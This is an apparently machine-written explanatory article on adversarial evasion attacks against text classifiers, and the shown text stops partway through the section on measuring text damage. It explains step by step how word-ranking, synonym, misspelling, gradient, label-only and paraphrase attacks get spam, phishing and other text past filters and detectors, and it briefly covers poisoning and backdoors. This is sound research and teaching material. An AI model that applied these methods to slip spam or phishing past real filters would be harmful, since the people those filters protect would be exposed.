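# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and what they cost in text quality

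## What is an adversarial attack on a text classifier, and why is it studied so much?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" or "legitimate mail", "praise" or "complaint", or "written by a person" or "generated by a language model". An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a text that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. Researchers began publishing on attacks against spam filters in the early 2000s, and have since studied them in almost every setting where someone benefits from getting a text past an automatic check.

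### From text to label

Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable values, called weights, set by training on labelled examples. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The network's layers then combine these vectors. In transformer models such as BERT and RoBERTa, each layer adjusts every token's vector according to the tokens around it. A last layer turns the result into one score per class, usually scaled to add up to 1.

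The operator sets a threshold to turn the classifier's score into a decision. If a spam filter's threshold is 0.5, an email with a spam score of 0.93 goes to the junk folder, while a reworded version with a score of 0.48 reaches the inbox. The attacker only needs to get the score below the threshold, not near zero.

The usual formal definition appears in a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*. The classifier is a function F that maps a text x to a label, and F(x) = y when the label is correct. An adversarial example is an altered text x′ for which F(x′) is no longer y, where the size of the alteration is below some limit δ. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) defines the limit as G(x, x′) ≤ ε, where G stands in for the distance between the original and altered text. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a complaint with a thank-you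 note, and the classifier would be right to change its label. An adversarial example must make the classifier assign the wrong label to a text whose true label has not changed.

Published examples do not always meet this condition. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025), in *Adversarial natural language processing*, illustrate single-word attacks by changing "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible". A classifier that switches from positive to negative after this edit is correct, because the opinion has changed, so the pair does not fit the definition. Another example has a grammatical defect. Wang and colleagues tried a known adversarial text on a commercial sentiment-analysis service, and its output went from negative to positive when they replaced the word "I" with "Excellent". The review may well still read as a complaint, but it now has an adjective in place of a pronoun.

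Ordinary noise can also cause errors. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) separates general robustness, which is resilience to natural, unintended variation, from adversarial robustness, which is resilience to malicious changes. A classifier that copes well with accidental typos, which can fall anywhere in a sentence, may still fail against a few chosen ones, because an attacker can try fifty typos and keep the one that lowers the score most.

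### Why text is a harder medium than images

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on images. A digital image is a grid of brightness values, and an attacker can shift each value by one step in 256 without anyone seeing a difference. Because the values are close to continuous, the attacker can compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the classifier's error fastest, and alter the image in that direction. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, write that language models are harder to attack mainly because text is not continuous in this way and because the altered text has to preserve the meaning of the original.

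An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "great". Wang and colleagues explain that the distance measures used for images don't carry over to text either. One of them, L0, counts how many pixels have changed. Applied to words, it gives the same value whether "good" becomes "fine" or "bad". Another, L∞, takes the largest single change, and it fails when a misspelt word is missing from the model's vocabulary and so has no vector. Newer models avoid this second problem by splitting unfamiliar words into familiar fragments, but L0 still gives the same value for a synonym as for an opposite.

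Every perturbation, or change an attack makes to a text's characters, words or sentences, is therefore a discrete edit that a reader can in principle see. Characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", are a partial exception, though a program that compares character codes finds them at once. Since edits cannot be made too small to see, researchers instead require them to preserve the meaning and read naturally. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), another survey, includes such requirements in its description of an attack, which consists of a goal, a set of permitted changes, a search method, and constraints that an altered text must meet to count as valid. Researchers choose these constraints themselves, so two studies may report the same success rate but count quite different things as successes. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) concludes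 that a test of robustness in language has to look at meaning, fluency and validity as well as changed labels.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute which tokens contribute most to its score. Vassilev and colleagues' full definition also includes access to the training data and the architecture. Few spammers have this kind of access to a commercial filter, but Vassilev and colleagues justify assuming it as a way to test against the worst case.

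In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the outputs. If a spam filter returns scores, and replacing one word lowers an email's score from 0.93 to 0.88, the attacker learns that the replacement helped, keeps it, and tries another. If the filter returns only the label "spam", the attacker can't tell whether a replacement helped until some version crosses the threshold. Attacks that work from labels alone therefore tend to need more queries, so any fair description of an attack includes its query budget, the number of times it may consult the classifier for one text. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against machine-learning classifiers in general. A public website that scores essays might plausibly allow a thousand queries about one text, but a mail provider is much less likely to.

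An attacker who can send the target only a few queries can instead train a substitute classifier, attack it with full knowledge of its weights, and send the resulting text to the real target. This often works because classifiers trained for the same task tend to make mistakes on similar inputs. In one case in the taxonomy, researchers used such a copy to evade the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint. Gray-box attacks fall between the white-box and black-box extremes. In these, the attacker has partial knowledge of the classifier, such as its architecture but not its weights.

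All of this describes evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished classifier. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes examples in the classifier's training data. Researchers demonstrated poisoning of spam filters in 2008. The survey *Machine Generated Text* (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022) describes how an attacker could use a language model to write many training examples that all contain a malicious signature the attacker wants to conceal. A backdoor attack combines poisoning with a later change to the input. *Backdoor attacks in text classification* (Eralp and Gürsoy, 2026) describes how the attacker embeds a hidden behaviour in the classifier that a particular trigger activates, so the attacker has to control both some of the training data and the later input.

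How much text quality matters depends on whether the attack happens during training or afterward. A poisoned training example can be clumsy if nobody screens the data, because a person may never read it. A message edited to evade a classifier is usually meant for a person, who receives the edited text.

### Attack success rate

The commonest measure of an evasion attack is the attack success rate, or ASR:

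ASR = (texts labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) ÷ (texts labelled correctly before the attack)

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 180 of 200 texts, an accuracy of 90%. The attack skips the 20 texts the classifier already gets wrong and causes it to mislabel 135 of the other 180. The attack success rate (ASR) is 135 ÷ 180, or 75%. The classifier still labels 45 of the 200 texts correctly, so its accuracy after the attack is 22.5%.

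A weaker classifier might start with 120 correct labels out of 200 and lose 75 of them. Its accuracy after the attack is again 45 ÷ 200, or 22.5%, but the ASR is only 75 ÷ 120, or 62.5%. Accuracy after the attack reflects both the errors the attack caused and those the classifier already made. When an attack touches only the correctly labelled texts, accuracy after the attack equals accuracy before it multiplied by (1 − ASR). This formula is useful for reading older work, because Wang and colleagues found that researchers generally reported accuracy or error rate, and sometimes the difference in accuracy before and after the attack.

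It also matters which texts the attacker would want to alter. Suppose the 200 texts are 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, and the classifier labels 90 of each correctly. If the attack gets 72 of the 90 detected spam messages through, the ASR on spam is 80%, while accuracy over the whole set is (18 + 90) ÷ 200, or 54%. The accuracy figure understates the spammer's success because it includes legitimate mail, which the spammer has no reason to alter.

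### Measures that do not depend on one threshold

Calculating an ASR requires a fixed threshold. Many studies of machine-text detectors, which classify texts as human-written or machine-written, instead report how well the detector's scores separate the two groups. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. For example, if three machine-written texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three human-written texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the machine-written text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. If an attack lowers the machine-written texts' scores to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2, they score higher in only five pairs, and the AUROC falls to about 0.56.

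An average over all pairs can hide how a detector performs at the threshold an operator would choose. Operators who fear false accusations set a high threshold. A suitable measure for them is the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, which is the share of machine-written texts the detector catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of human-written ones. For example, suppose there are 1,000 texts of each kind, and the threshold is set so that just 10 human-written texts score above it. If 620 machine-written texts also score above it, the TPR at 1% FPR is 62%.

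A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a TPR of zero at 1% FPR. If 50 of the 1,000 human-written texts score higher than every machine-written text and the other 950 score lower than all the machine-written texts, the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold that flags only 10 human-written texts must lie among the top 50, above every machine-written text, so the detector catches none of the machine-written texts.

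Even a false positive rate of 1% can affect many people. Crothers and colleagues point out that machine-written text may be a small minority of what a detector checks, and that the consequences of a flag range from an extra verification step to the denial of a scholarship. Given 100,000 human-written and 1,000 machine-written texts, the detector with a true positive rate of 62% would catch 620 machine-written texts and wrongly flag 1,000 human-written ones.

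### Opponents who adapt

Researchers measure all this because many text classifiers face people trying to evade them, as spam filters were the first to do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of research, goes back to Dalvi and co-authors, who showed that slight changes to spam could evade linear filters, and to Lowd and Meek, whose "good word" attacks pad a message with words typical of legitimate mail. The survey disputes the widespread belief that the field began in 2014, when Szegedy and co-authors fooled image networks with tiny perturbations. The spam literature was about ten years old by then.

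The same situation arises in other settings. A phishing email has to get past a filter before anyone can click on its link. An influence campaign needs its posts to survive moderation; Crothers and colleagues mention that Facebook, Reddit and Twitter have released data on past campaigns, including operations attributed to 22 countries. Wang and colleagues describe sellers who could doctor reviews so that sentiment analysis raises their own products or sinks a competitor's. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) treats moderation as a system under attack. Machine-text detectors are a later example, and part of the demand for them comes from cases like one project in which text from the language model GPT-2 came to make up half of the comments submitted to a US federal consultation website.

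It is less certain how much real opponents use the methods in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues say that many evasion attacks exist only as demonstrations in research settings. They also report a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing webpages had marked as uncertain. The study identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. Because the study concerned pictures of webpages, it is only indirect evidence about text, but it suggests that opponents adapt by the simplest means that works.

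Adaptation also helps to explain the size of the literature, since each published defence becomes a target for the next attack. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning, across all kinds of data, on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024. For text alone, Wang and colleagues had found 47 papers by the end of November 2019, of which 43 were about attacks, three about testing and verification, and one about defence. Attack papers still outnumber defence papers in the wider field. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) lists a 2026 survey of adversarial samples that cites 56 attack papers and 31 defence papers. Tekeste and colleagues last updated their search in March 2026 and cite 253 items. They name language processing and image classification as areas of high research activity, but they list certified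 robustness for language, a mathematical guarantee that no permitted edit will change the label, among the gaps.

Most of these attack papers report how many labels changed, which doesn't measure the quality of the altered texts. In the example of the 200 texts, the ASR of 75% means that 135 labels changed, and it would still be 75% if half of those 135 texts had become gibberish. Crothers and colleagues call the loss of text quality an often overlooked element of attacks on neural classifiers. They have in mind messages that pass the filter but don't work on the reader, such as a phishing email full of typos.

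## How do the attacks change a text?

An attacker has to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. A 150-word review with 50 possible replacements for each word allows 7,500 single changes and about 28 million pairs of changes, far more than anyone could submit to a filter. Most published attacks therefore begin by estimating which words affect the classifier's score most, and use the rest of their queries on those words.

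### Ranking the words and replacing them

The estimate usually comes from deletion. The attack submits the whole text once, then submits it again with each word left out in turn, and records how far the score for the correct label falls. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced an attack called TextFooler that defines the importance of a word wᵢ in a text X with correct label Y as

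I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)

where F_Y is the classifier's score for label Y and X∖wᵢ is the text without the word. If the deletion alone changes the label, to Z, the formula also counts the rise in the new label's score:

I(wᵢ) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)] + [F_Z(X∖wᵢ) − F_Z(X)]

Take an invented review, "The opening drags, but the ending is superb." Suppose a classifier gives it a positive score of 0.80 and a negative score of 0.20. The importance of its four content words might come out like this:

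| Word removed | Positive score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | (0.80 − 0.35) + (0.65 − 0.20) = 0.90 |
| ending | 0.73 | 0.80 − 0.73 = 0.07 |
| opening | 0.78 | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 |
| drags | 0.93 | 0.80 − 0.93 = −0.13 |

TextFooler doesn't replace "the", "but" and "is", because replacing function words tends to break the grammar. "Drags" has a negative importance because it lowered the positive score, so the attack would reach it last.

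The attack now tries replacements for "superb". Suppose "excellent" gives a positive score of 0.79, "magnificent" 0.72 and "wondrous" 0.56. None of them brings the score below 0.5, so the attack keeps "wondrous", which lowers it the most, and moves on to "ending". With "wondrous" in place, "finale" gives 0.52, "conclusion" 0.44 and "termination" 0.31. The last two change the label, and TextFooler picks "conclusion" because it keeps the sentence closer in meaning to the original. The result is "The opening drags, but the conclusion is wondrous." A person would still read this as praise, in slightly odd English, but the classifier now labels it negative.

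This took 15 queries: one for the full text, eight for the deletions (the attack scores function words before it discards them) and six for the replacements. The search is greedy, meaning it settles each word before going on to the next and doesn't go back. It never checks whether "conclusion" would have been enough with "superb" left in place, so it can damage a text more than necessary.

### Misspelled words

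*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, which follows the same two steps but replaces important words with misspellings. It can rank words by replacing each with an "unknown" marker and measuring the drop in the classifier's output. Other scores suit recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. A word's temporal head score is the difference between the classifier's output on the text up to and including that word and its output on the text that ends one word earlier. The temporal tail score is the same difference, with and without the word, for the text from that word to the end. A combined score adds the two.

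DeepWordBug swaps two neighbouring letters, substitutes a letter, deletes one or inserts one, so "Artist" can become "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst". The attack limits the total edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, so a swap counts as two edits.

The attack tries to preserve how the text looks. Gao and colleagues reason that people can read past a few typos, whereas a word-level classifier with a fixed dictionary treats "Artsit" as an unknown word and loses all the information in "Artist". This also explains why the type of misspelling made little difference in their tests, except for swaps, which used up the allowed edits twice as fast. But the attack also harmed a classifier that reads individual characters and has no such dictionary, though less severely.

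An attack using temporal tail scores and a limit of 30 edits cut the accuracy of a word-level recurrent network from 96.4% to 25.8% on the Enron collection of spam and legitimate email, and from 90.5% to 21.3% on AG's News, a set of short news items. The news items average 41 words, so 30 edits to different words would misspell nearly three quarters of a typical item. The published algorithm uses all the edits it is allowed, even if the label changes sooner. Gao and colleagues report that many texts evaded the classifier with only five edits. The damage therefore ranges from a handful of visible typos to far more than a careful reader would attribute to haste.

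### Synonyms: TextFooler

Jin and colleagues objected that misspellings produce unnatural text, and built TextFooler to preserve meaning and grammar. For each important word, it takes up to 50 neighbours from a set of word embeddings, which are vectors that place words of similar meaning close together. Ordinary embeddings also place opposites such as "good" and "bad" near each other, because they appear in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses embeddings that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. A neighbour must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word (1 means the vectors point the same way).

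Candidates then pass through two filters. A part-of-speech filter discards any word that doesn't have the same grammatical role as the original, so a noun can only replace a noun. A sentence-similarity filter uses a separate neural network to turn the whole text before and after the change into vectors, and discards the change if the vectors are too far apart. The attack uses only the remaining candidates to try to change the label.

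These are the original results against BERT, then among the strongest text classifiers. The attack success rates are calculated from the accuracies that Jin and colleagues reported for 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
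| IMDB (full film reviews) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News (long articles) | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

TextFooler was even more effective against older networks. It cut a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 89.2% to zero by changing 3.5% of the words. These results made it the standard comparison for later attacks, but they date from 2019, and the classifiers tested were small by present standards. The success rates also count every text that passed the attack's own filters, regardless of how a person would have judged it.

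Jin and colleagues describe three typical errors. First, a replacement can match the wrong sense of a word. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other" because "show" and "testify" can both mean to give evidence. Second, grammatical errors get past the part-of-speech filter when a word can be more than one part of speech, as when "biking" became "motorcycle" in "A man with headphones is biking". Third, a replacement can change content that the task depends on. In textual entailment, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat running, but it no longer follows if "kid" is replaced with "girl".

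Another of their examples of a good replacement changes "melrose place" to "melrose spot" in a film review. The two words are near synonyms, but *Melrose Place* is the title of a television series, so the change removes the reviewer's comparison, a defect they don't mention.

Stricter protection of a text's meaning makes the attack less successful. BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 11.5% with the sentence-similarity filter and to 6.2% without it, but the candidates produced without it included "melrose mise" and described faces as "very diction" instead of "very expressive".

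### Replacements from masked language models

TextFooler looks for synonyms of a word without considering the words around it. Three attacks from 2020 instead get replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. Attacks on BERT classifiers have used BERT to supply the replacements, because BERT is a masked language model before it is adapted for classification.

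Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, rank words by masking them one at a time rather than deleting them. They then give BERT the complete sentence and take its most probable words at each position as candidate replacements. They leave the word visible because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit equally well. For a rare word that BERT splits into fragments, the attack tries combinations of fragments and keeps those that form the most plausible words. On Yelp, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, with 273 queries per text. The paper reports that TextFooler reduced accuracy to 6.6% by changing 12.8% of the words, with 743 queries per text.

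The replacements fit their context but don't necessarily mean the same as the original words. As Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) explain in *BAE*, a masked language model may well replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good", because "bad" fits the sentence even though it reverses the opinion. BAE therefore filters its changes by sentence similarity, and filters replacements by part of speech too. For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, but Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of its replacements are still opposites of the original word or unrelated to it. In one of their examples, a reviewer who "highly" recommends a film instead "inordinately" recommends it, which sounds unnatural.

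BAE can also insert words next to the important ones. An insertion leaves every original word in place, so it tends to score well on automatic measures of similarity, but it adds claims that the original didn't make. BAE turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into a sentence about a "lovely film platform" offering "pleasant delights". TextFooler turned the same sentence into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", which is ungrammatical and has lost most of its meaning, so the damage is easier to notice than BAE's.

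CLARE, the attack in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, adds merging to replacement and insertion. A merger turns two neighbouring words into one, which shortens the text. For each operation at each position, CLARE considers only new words that are probable enough in context and keep the sentence similar enough to the original, and chooses the one that lowers the correct label's score most. It then keeps the most damaging of the three operations at each position and applies them, starting with the most damaging, until the label changes. Because CLARE tries the new words before it ranks the positions, it doesn't waste effort on an important word that has no good replacement.

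Merging can delete facts. One of the paper's examples reduces "New York" to "York", and another merges it into "Seattle". Both results are grammatical, and a news classifier's topic label would still be correct, but the news story would name the wrong city.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks using Yelp reviews. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 51.5 for the unaltered reviews.

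| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163.3 | 1.23 |
| TextFooler with a fluency filter | 34.0% | 17.4% | 90.0 | 1.21 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 90.8 | 0.27 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 83.5 | 0.25 |

The fluency filter rejects synonyms that a language model scores as out of place, and it eliminated more than half of TextFooler's successes. Drawing replacements from a masked language model avoids most of that loss, because nearly all the candidates are already fluent. The table comes from CLARE's developers, who had an interest in the outcome. Success rates also depend heavily on the set-up. TextFooler and BERT-Attack reached 93% and about 95% on Yelp in their own papers, which used differently trained classifiers and a different selection of texts.

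### Using the classifier's gradients

All these attacks are black-box and use most of their queries to test the effect of each change. An attacker with the classifier's weights can estimate this effect without trying the changes. Ebrahimi and co-authors showed how in *HotFlip* (2017), an attack on a classifier that reads text character by character.

The estimate uses the loss L, a number that rises as the classifier's output gets further from the correct label. The classifier represents each position in the text as a long row of zeros with a single 1 marking which word (or character) stands there. Replacing word a with word b at position i means changing a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1. *OutFlip* (2021), which reuses the method to generate training examples, sets out the word-level version, in which the estimated change in the loss is

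ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂xᵢ,b − ∂L/∂xᵢ,a

where the two terms are the gradients of the loss for b and for a at that position. If the gradient is −1.1 for "superb", −0.9 for "excellent" and 0.3 for "wondrous", then "excellent" should raise the loss by 0.2 and "wondrous" by 1.4. A single pass backward through the network gives these values for every word in the vocabulary at every position. They are only approximations, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny step and replacing a word is a large one, so the attacker still has to run the classifier on the edited text to see whether the label has changed.

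HotFlip uses a beam search to combine several changes, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020). At each step, the search keeps a few of the most promising combinations rather than only the best one, so it is less likely than a greedy search to get stuck with a poor early choice.

HotFlip preserves a text mainly by changing little of it. Its paper includes examples in which changing one character is enough to change the classifier's prediction. The word-level version also requires the new word to be similar to the old one and have the same part of speech. Character edits introduce typos, and word edits introduce loose synonyms. Gradients help the attacker find effective edits sooner, but they don't measure how the edited text will read.

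### When the attacker sees only the label

The ranking step needs scores. Without them, nearly every word has the same importance, because deleting a single word rarely changes the label.

Label-only attacks work backward from a text that the classifier already mislabels. HQA-Attack, a method from 2023, first replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, which usually takes many more replacements than necessary. It then restores the original words wherever the label stays wrong without the replacement. For the remaining replacements, it looks for synonyms that bring the text closer to the original meaning and accepts them only if the label stays wrong.

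In the film review example, the attack might start from "The gap slogs, but the termination is glorious." It can restore "opening" and "drags" without losing the negative label, but not "ending" or "superb". It then tries milder synonyms for those two, and might finish with "conclusion" and "wondrous", as before.

HQA-Attack is designed to preserve overall similarity to the original, but like TextFooler it leaves synonyms that don't quite suit their context. The two kinds of attack differ in what happens when the query budget runs out. TextFooler leaves a lightly edited text that the classifier still labels correctly, while a label-only attack stopped halfway through its repairs leaves a text that evades the classifier but still contains many unnecessary changes.

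### Rewriting whole passages

A language model can also rewrite the whole message. The attacker asks for several paraphrases, submits each one to the classifier and keeps whichever gets the lowest score or changes the label. If the classifier returns scores, the attacker can show the language model the best version so far and ask for variations on it. Testing 20 paraphrases takes 20 queries. Each paraphrase changes the wording, sentence structure and order of ideas together, so this search is much coarser than one that tests single words.

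A capable model usually keeps a text fluent when it rewrites it. It rarely produces anything like "we assumed faultless services", which TextFooler put into a restaurant review. Rewriting is more likely to damage the content. A customer who writes "You charged me twice on 3 May and I have called four times" might get back "I was billed more than once in early May and have contacted you repeatedly." The rewrite reads normally, but it drops the exact date, the number of charges and the number of calls, which a complaints department needs. A phishing email could lose its urgency in the same way, and a personal review could lose its writer's voice.

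The share of words changed, which the papers on word replacement report as a sign of quality, means little for rewriting attacks. A paraphrase may be faithful even if nearly every word is different, and a single changed date may make it unfaithful. Judging how much a rewriting attack has harmed a text requires comparing the facts, tone and purpose of the original and the rewrite.

### Searched edits and random noise

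Much of an attack's success comes from the search for damaging edits. Gao and colleagues compared DeepWordBug with a version that made the same kinds of misspelling, with the same limit of 30 edits, in randomly chosen words. Across eight datasets, the random version reduced the word-level network's accuracy by an average of 6.8% of its original value, compared with 44% to 68% when they ranked the words. On the Enron emails, however, random misspellings alone reduced accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8%.

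Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison for TextFooler, with BERT as the target. Their weakened version picked the words to change at random but still searched for the most damaging synonym for each, and it changed the same share of words as the full attack. BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3% after the weakened attack and 11.5% after the full one. On AG's News, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%.

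Ranking words by importance matters less when the text is short and the attack can change as many words as it needs. Li, Ma and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on pairs of sentences. When it started with the least important words, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 27.2%, not much worse for the attacker than the 20.2% from a random order. Starting with the most important words lowered accuracy to 7.9% and took fewer changes (8.8% of the words rather than 15%). A good search for replacements can make up for a poor choice of words to attack, but it changes more of the text.

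An attack without either part of the search may have little effect. *Evasion Attacks*, a small study presented at a student-oriented computing symposium in March 2026, trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to recognise spam text messages, which it did with 98.75% accuracy. The study then applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, first replacing characters with lookalike digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", then adding extra spaces, and finally adding a polite "Thanks for your time." None of the messages it shows went from spam to legitimate. The classifier had at first missed one of them, with a spam score near 0, and the substituted characters raised that score to nearly 1.

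The study gives an idea of what a spammer can expect from applying a standard list of tricks blindly. It doesn't show whether the classifier would withstand an attack, because nobody searched for edits that would work against it and the sample is very small. But even random edits become a search when the attacker can keep trying new ones. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study of attacks on classifiers of many sizes, includes an attack that appends ten random tokens to a text and draws another ten until the classifier errs or the budget runs out.

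### How vulnerable are current classifiers?

The early papers give mixed evidence on whether newer and larger models are harder to mislead. TextFooler and BAE were generally less successful against BERT, now an old and small model itself, than against older networks that didn't start from a pre-trained language model. But BERT's larger version, with about three times as many parameters (weights), was little harder to mislead than the smaller one. The accuracies that Li, Ma and colleagues report for BERT-Attack imply a success rate of about 87% on IMDB against both sizes. On Yelp it was 95% against the smaller model and 92% against the larger.

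TextFooler is still effective. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) tested it against classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and it consistently had a higher success rate than A2T, a gradient-guided attack. These models date from 2018 and 2019, though they are still widely used as classifiers because they take little compute to run.

The broadest evidence on model size comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues' *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024; conference version 2025). They turned language models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews. Before any attack, size made little difference to accuracy on the spam task. Even in their worst training runs, the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate and the largest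 99%.

The attacks used by Howe and colleagues append tokens to the text and leave the original words alone. The strongest, GCG, is a white-box method that adds ten tokens and improves them over many rounds. Like HotFlip, it uses gradients to shortlist promising changes, then tests them and keeps the best. Another, BEAST, builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, drawing candidates from a language model so that the addition looks less like gibberish. In a check on a sample of texts, BEAST's additions got past a filter that rejects text with high perplexity. The original message stays intact, but it is followed by a string of words that don't belong. Howe and colleagues checked a sample by hand to make sure that the additions hadn't changed the true labels.

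Larger classifiers resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On judging which of two words is longer, size made no visible difference. Results were just as mixed for Qwen2.5, a much more capable family. Its larger models resisted better on IMDB and on judging whether an answer is harmless, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues used stronger attacks on some tasks than on others, so their success rates can show the effect of size within a task but not which task is most vulnerable.

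For all the models and attacks, the success rate rose as the attacker used more computation. Larger Pythia classifiers took more rounds to defeat than small ones, whereas Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took about the same number. Each round takes more computation against a larger model, however, so size increases the computation an attack needs even where it doesn't prevent the error.

It's less clear whether the same holds for edits inside the text. Howe and colleagues mention earlier work that found that size helped somewhat against word substitution, and a classifier that handles synonyms well could still be fooled by a meaningless suffix. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found no steady gain from size in reward models, a related kind of model that scores a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. Of the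 three it tested, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often as the models got larger.

None of these tests includes classifiers built on the largest language models. Howe and colleagues stopped at 14 billion parameters because of the computing power required, although the Qwen2.5 family goes up to 72 billion.

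## How can damage to a text be measured?

An attack on a text classifier can damage a text in five ways: it can change the true label, change the meaning, harm the grammar or fluency, make the text look tampered with, or make it useless to its sender. These don't always occur together. Suppose a fraudster's message reads "Your account is locked. Call 0800 555 0142 before noon to restore access." A language model rewrites it to get past a filter but swaps two digits: "We have locked your account. To regain access, please ring 0800 555 0124 before noon." The new message is still phishing, so its true label hasn't changed. It is also grammatical, looks normal, and keeps nearly all of the original meaning. But the victim will now call the wrong number, so the message is useless to the fraudster.

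*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes some of these kinds of damage using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact. Replacing "compare" with "compares" introduces a grammatical error but keeps the meaning. Replacing "Shall I" with "Am I gonna" preserves both, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered the line, because Shakespeare never used "gonna". An edit that preserves meaning can also change a text's correct label. If a classifier sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" may do so.

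How much each kind of damage matters depends on the sender and the reader. As Morris and colleagues point out, a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper. People who download a pirated PDF know someone has altered the file and don't mind, as long as they can read it. Each available measure covers only part of the damage.

### Counting edits

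The simplest measures are edit distance, which many studies divide by the length of the longer text, and the share of words changed. Both are exact, take little computation, and show how much of the original wording remains.

Edit distance counts the characters changed in a text but doesn't measure how the changes affect its meaning. For example, in the review "I would recommend this hotel to anyone with children," replacing "children" with "kids" gives an edit distance of 6 and preserves the meaning. Adding "not" before "recommend" reverses the recommendation but gives an edit distance of 4 (three letters and a space), so this version counts as closer to the original.

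### Comparing sentence embeddings

To measure meaning, most studies of word replacement use a sentence encoder, the kind of network behind TextFooler's sentence-similarity filter. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, called embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

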